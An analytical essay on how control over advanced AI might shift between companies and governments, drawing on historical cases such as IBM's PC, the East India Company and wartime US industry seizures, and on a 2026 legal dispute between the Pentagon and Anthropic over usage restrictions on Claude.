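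IBM's reputation made its personal computer the standard for business, and competitors then used that standard to compete with IBM. Compaq's engineers wrote their own version of the startup software without copying IBM's code, and in 1983 the company began selling a machine that ran the same programs. In 1986 Compaq launched a computer with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did.

IBM tried to regain control. It bought 12% of Intel in 1982 and later increased its stake to about 20%, but had sold it by the end of 1987. That year it introduced computers with a new internal design that competitors would have to pay to use. Nine competitors, led by Compaq, responded with their own design. By the early 1990s, Microsoft and Intel had more influence than IBM over how personal computers were designed, and in 2005 IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

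This took about ten years. Anyone who had judged the contest after two would probably have named IBM the winner.

Customers could replace an IBM computer with a Compaq, but neither company could easily replace Microsoft or Intel. If AI develops in the same way, control will go to whoever supplies the part that is hardest to replace. At present that part is more likely to be chips than models. A customer who loses access to the best model can usually switch to one that is a few months behind, whereas nobody can quickly replace TSMC or ASML.

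Capital matters too, because developers need a lot of it to buy chips. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors do not necessarily gain control, since a company can sell shares with few voting rights.

The comparison with IBM is limited because a personal computer could not design a better processor or operating system by itself. A company with sufficiently advanced AI might use it to design its own chips and replace its suppliers, in which case having the best model would matter much more.

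### How the British state took over the East India Company

Rivalry between companies can also end with the state in control. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the English East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It competed with companies including the Dutch and French ones and, from 1698, a second English company that had lent the government £2 million in return for its privileges. The two English companies merged in 1709.

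The British East India Company fought French forces in India and defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India and had an army of more than 200,000 men.

The British government gained control of the East India Company in stages. In 1773 the company needed a government loan, and Parliament began to regulate how it ruled. A 1784 law put a government board in charge of its political decisions. The company needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years, and Parliament used these renewals to end its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. After Indian soldiers and civilians rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown. Shareholders kept receiving a guaranteed dividend until 1874.

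The rebellion of 1857 led to control of India passing from the East India Company to the British government in 1858, but India remained under British control throughout. The transfer completed a process of increasing government supervision that had begun 85 years earlier. The company had outlasted its commercial rivals, but its success gave the government more reason to supervise it.

AI companies have no territory or armies, and they depend on governments for building permits, export licences and legal protection. A long transition would give a government more chances to demand something in return.

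### Telephones in 1918 and steel in 1952

American presidents have taken over major industries in several wars. The telephone takeover of 1918 and the steel seizure of 1952 had very different results. In July 1918 Congress authorised President Wilson to take control of the telephone system, and the Post Office ran it from August 1918 until the end of July 1919. The managers of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, stayed in their jobs, and the government guaranteed payments to its shareholders. In June 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the government's power to set telephone charges over a state's objections. AT&T got its network back with higher charges in force.

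The fighting stopped in November 1918, so most of the period of government control came in peacetime. That control was still temporary, unlike the transfer of American Marconi's stations to RCA.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He acted without Congress, which had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three less than two months later, on 2 June. The steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks while the war continued.

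Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. A war therefore does not automatically give the American government control of a company, and much depends on which laws Congress has passed or is willing to pass.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

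In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave it three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using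 its technology.

The courts have since ruled in opposite ways, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under one of them. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The company's motives did not affect the ruling. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissenting view that the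 law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's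 Case Next?*, 2026).

The disagreement is over how far the Pentagon can go in punishing an AI supplier that refuses its terms. Nobody disputes that it may buy from another supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on the grounds that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no access to the models once the Pentagon had installed them, which weakens this argument. The concern still applies to later versions, which Anthropic would train.

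### How competition helps the government

Hegseth's threat was stronger because he could turn to other companies. Suppose each company has a 70% chance of refusing a government demand, independently of the others. The chance that the government finds no willing company is 70% if only one can do the work, 34% if three can, and 12% if six can.

Companies' refusals of a government demand may not be independent, though. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic. If skilled staff at several companies object to the same demand, the government has fewer alternatives than the number of companies suggests.

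The Pentagon also remained partly dependent on Anthropic. It required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while prohibiting other contractors from using the model. Judge Lin noted that the government was still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. An installed model keeps working after a dispute but soon becomes outdated, so a government that wants the best model has to deal with whoever trains it.

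Anthropic also kept its access to funding while the designation was in force. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it completed its record stock market listing during that time.

### How a war could shift control to the state

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Because Hegseth did not carry out his threat, no court has decided whether the act can force an AI company to remove limits on how customers use its models.

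Priority orders could shift a lot of control without changing ownership. Suppose American AI companies together have 100 units of compute and use 95 for commercial customers and their own research. If wartime orders claimed 60 units, the companies would still own all 100 but could decide how to use only 40. America's total compute and its lead over China would not change.

War may also make judges less willing to interfere. In April 2026, when the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", presumably the one with Iran. Iran has no leading AI company and was not fighting over AI, but the conflict still gave the American government an advantage over an American company. The court's final ruling in September rested on its reading of the law and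 the Constitution, so the war's effect may have been limited. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in 1952 despite a much bloodier war, but he had no law to rely on.

A government could go further and run AI development itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that rivals would not simply accept such a project and might try to stop it. The project would also need people who can build the systems, and many of them work for the companies the government would take over. If they left, the government might own the data centres but make little progress. American firms had a similar problem when they acquired German chemical patents and plants without German chemists.

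A government takeover matters less if it lasts for only a small part of the transition. A year of government control, as with the telephones, would be half of a two-year transition but only a twentieth of a twenty-year one. In the longer transition, the companies might get control back long before the end. But if the takeover is still in force when someone gains a decisive strategic advantage, the state could keep control for good.

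### Whether one company will win too early for rivalry to matter

All of this assumes that rivalry continues. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how it might end. In his scenario, advanced AI continues to need huge investment and secret knowledge, so few companies can compete. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give these companies special legal treatment. The companies use this advantage to take over other industries, such as energy and logistics, and then become part of the security state through partnerships with government. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme and says that the concentration depends on how easy and cheap it is to catch up with the best models.

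Suppose he is right that the leader becomes harder to catch, and suppose the chance of losing control starts at 10% a year but falls by a fifth each year. By the survival formula, the leader then has a 63% chance of keeping control without interruption for ten years and a 60% chance of keeping it for twenty. With a constant 10% annual risk, the twenty-year chance was 12%. A longer transition therefore gives rivalry more scope to move control only if turnover continues.

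Rivalry between AI companies has continued so far. If one company were pulling away, its models should stay at the top for longer. Apart from GPT-4's, the longest leads by a single model on Epoch's index all began in 2024 and lasted 84 to 98 days. The longest completed lead that began in 2025 lasted 61 days. Leads have shortened partly because companies release models more often and so replace their own top models sooner, but the lead has also continued to move between companies.

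Companies that are behind can still catch up, since the best open models remain only a few months behind the best closed ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among AI companies on its index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had led Epoch's separate index more than once, but ranked no higher than fourth on this one.

These rankings cover only models that companies have made available for testing. A company could be much further ahead with a model it keeps private. If that company's AI greatly sped up its research, past turnover would be a poor guide to the future. METR's findings at Anthropic make this possibility harder to dismiss.

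The evidence so far is therefore against a single winner in models, although it fits a market with only a few serious competitors. The supply of advanced chips is already much more concentrated, and customers there have fewer alternatives. If a single AI company did win early, it would still have to deal with its government. The government would find it harder to threaten a monopoly with replacement, but it would also have a stronger reason to take control, as the British state did when the East India Company succeeded.
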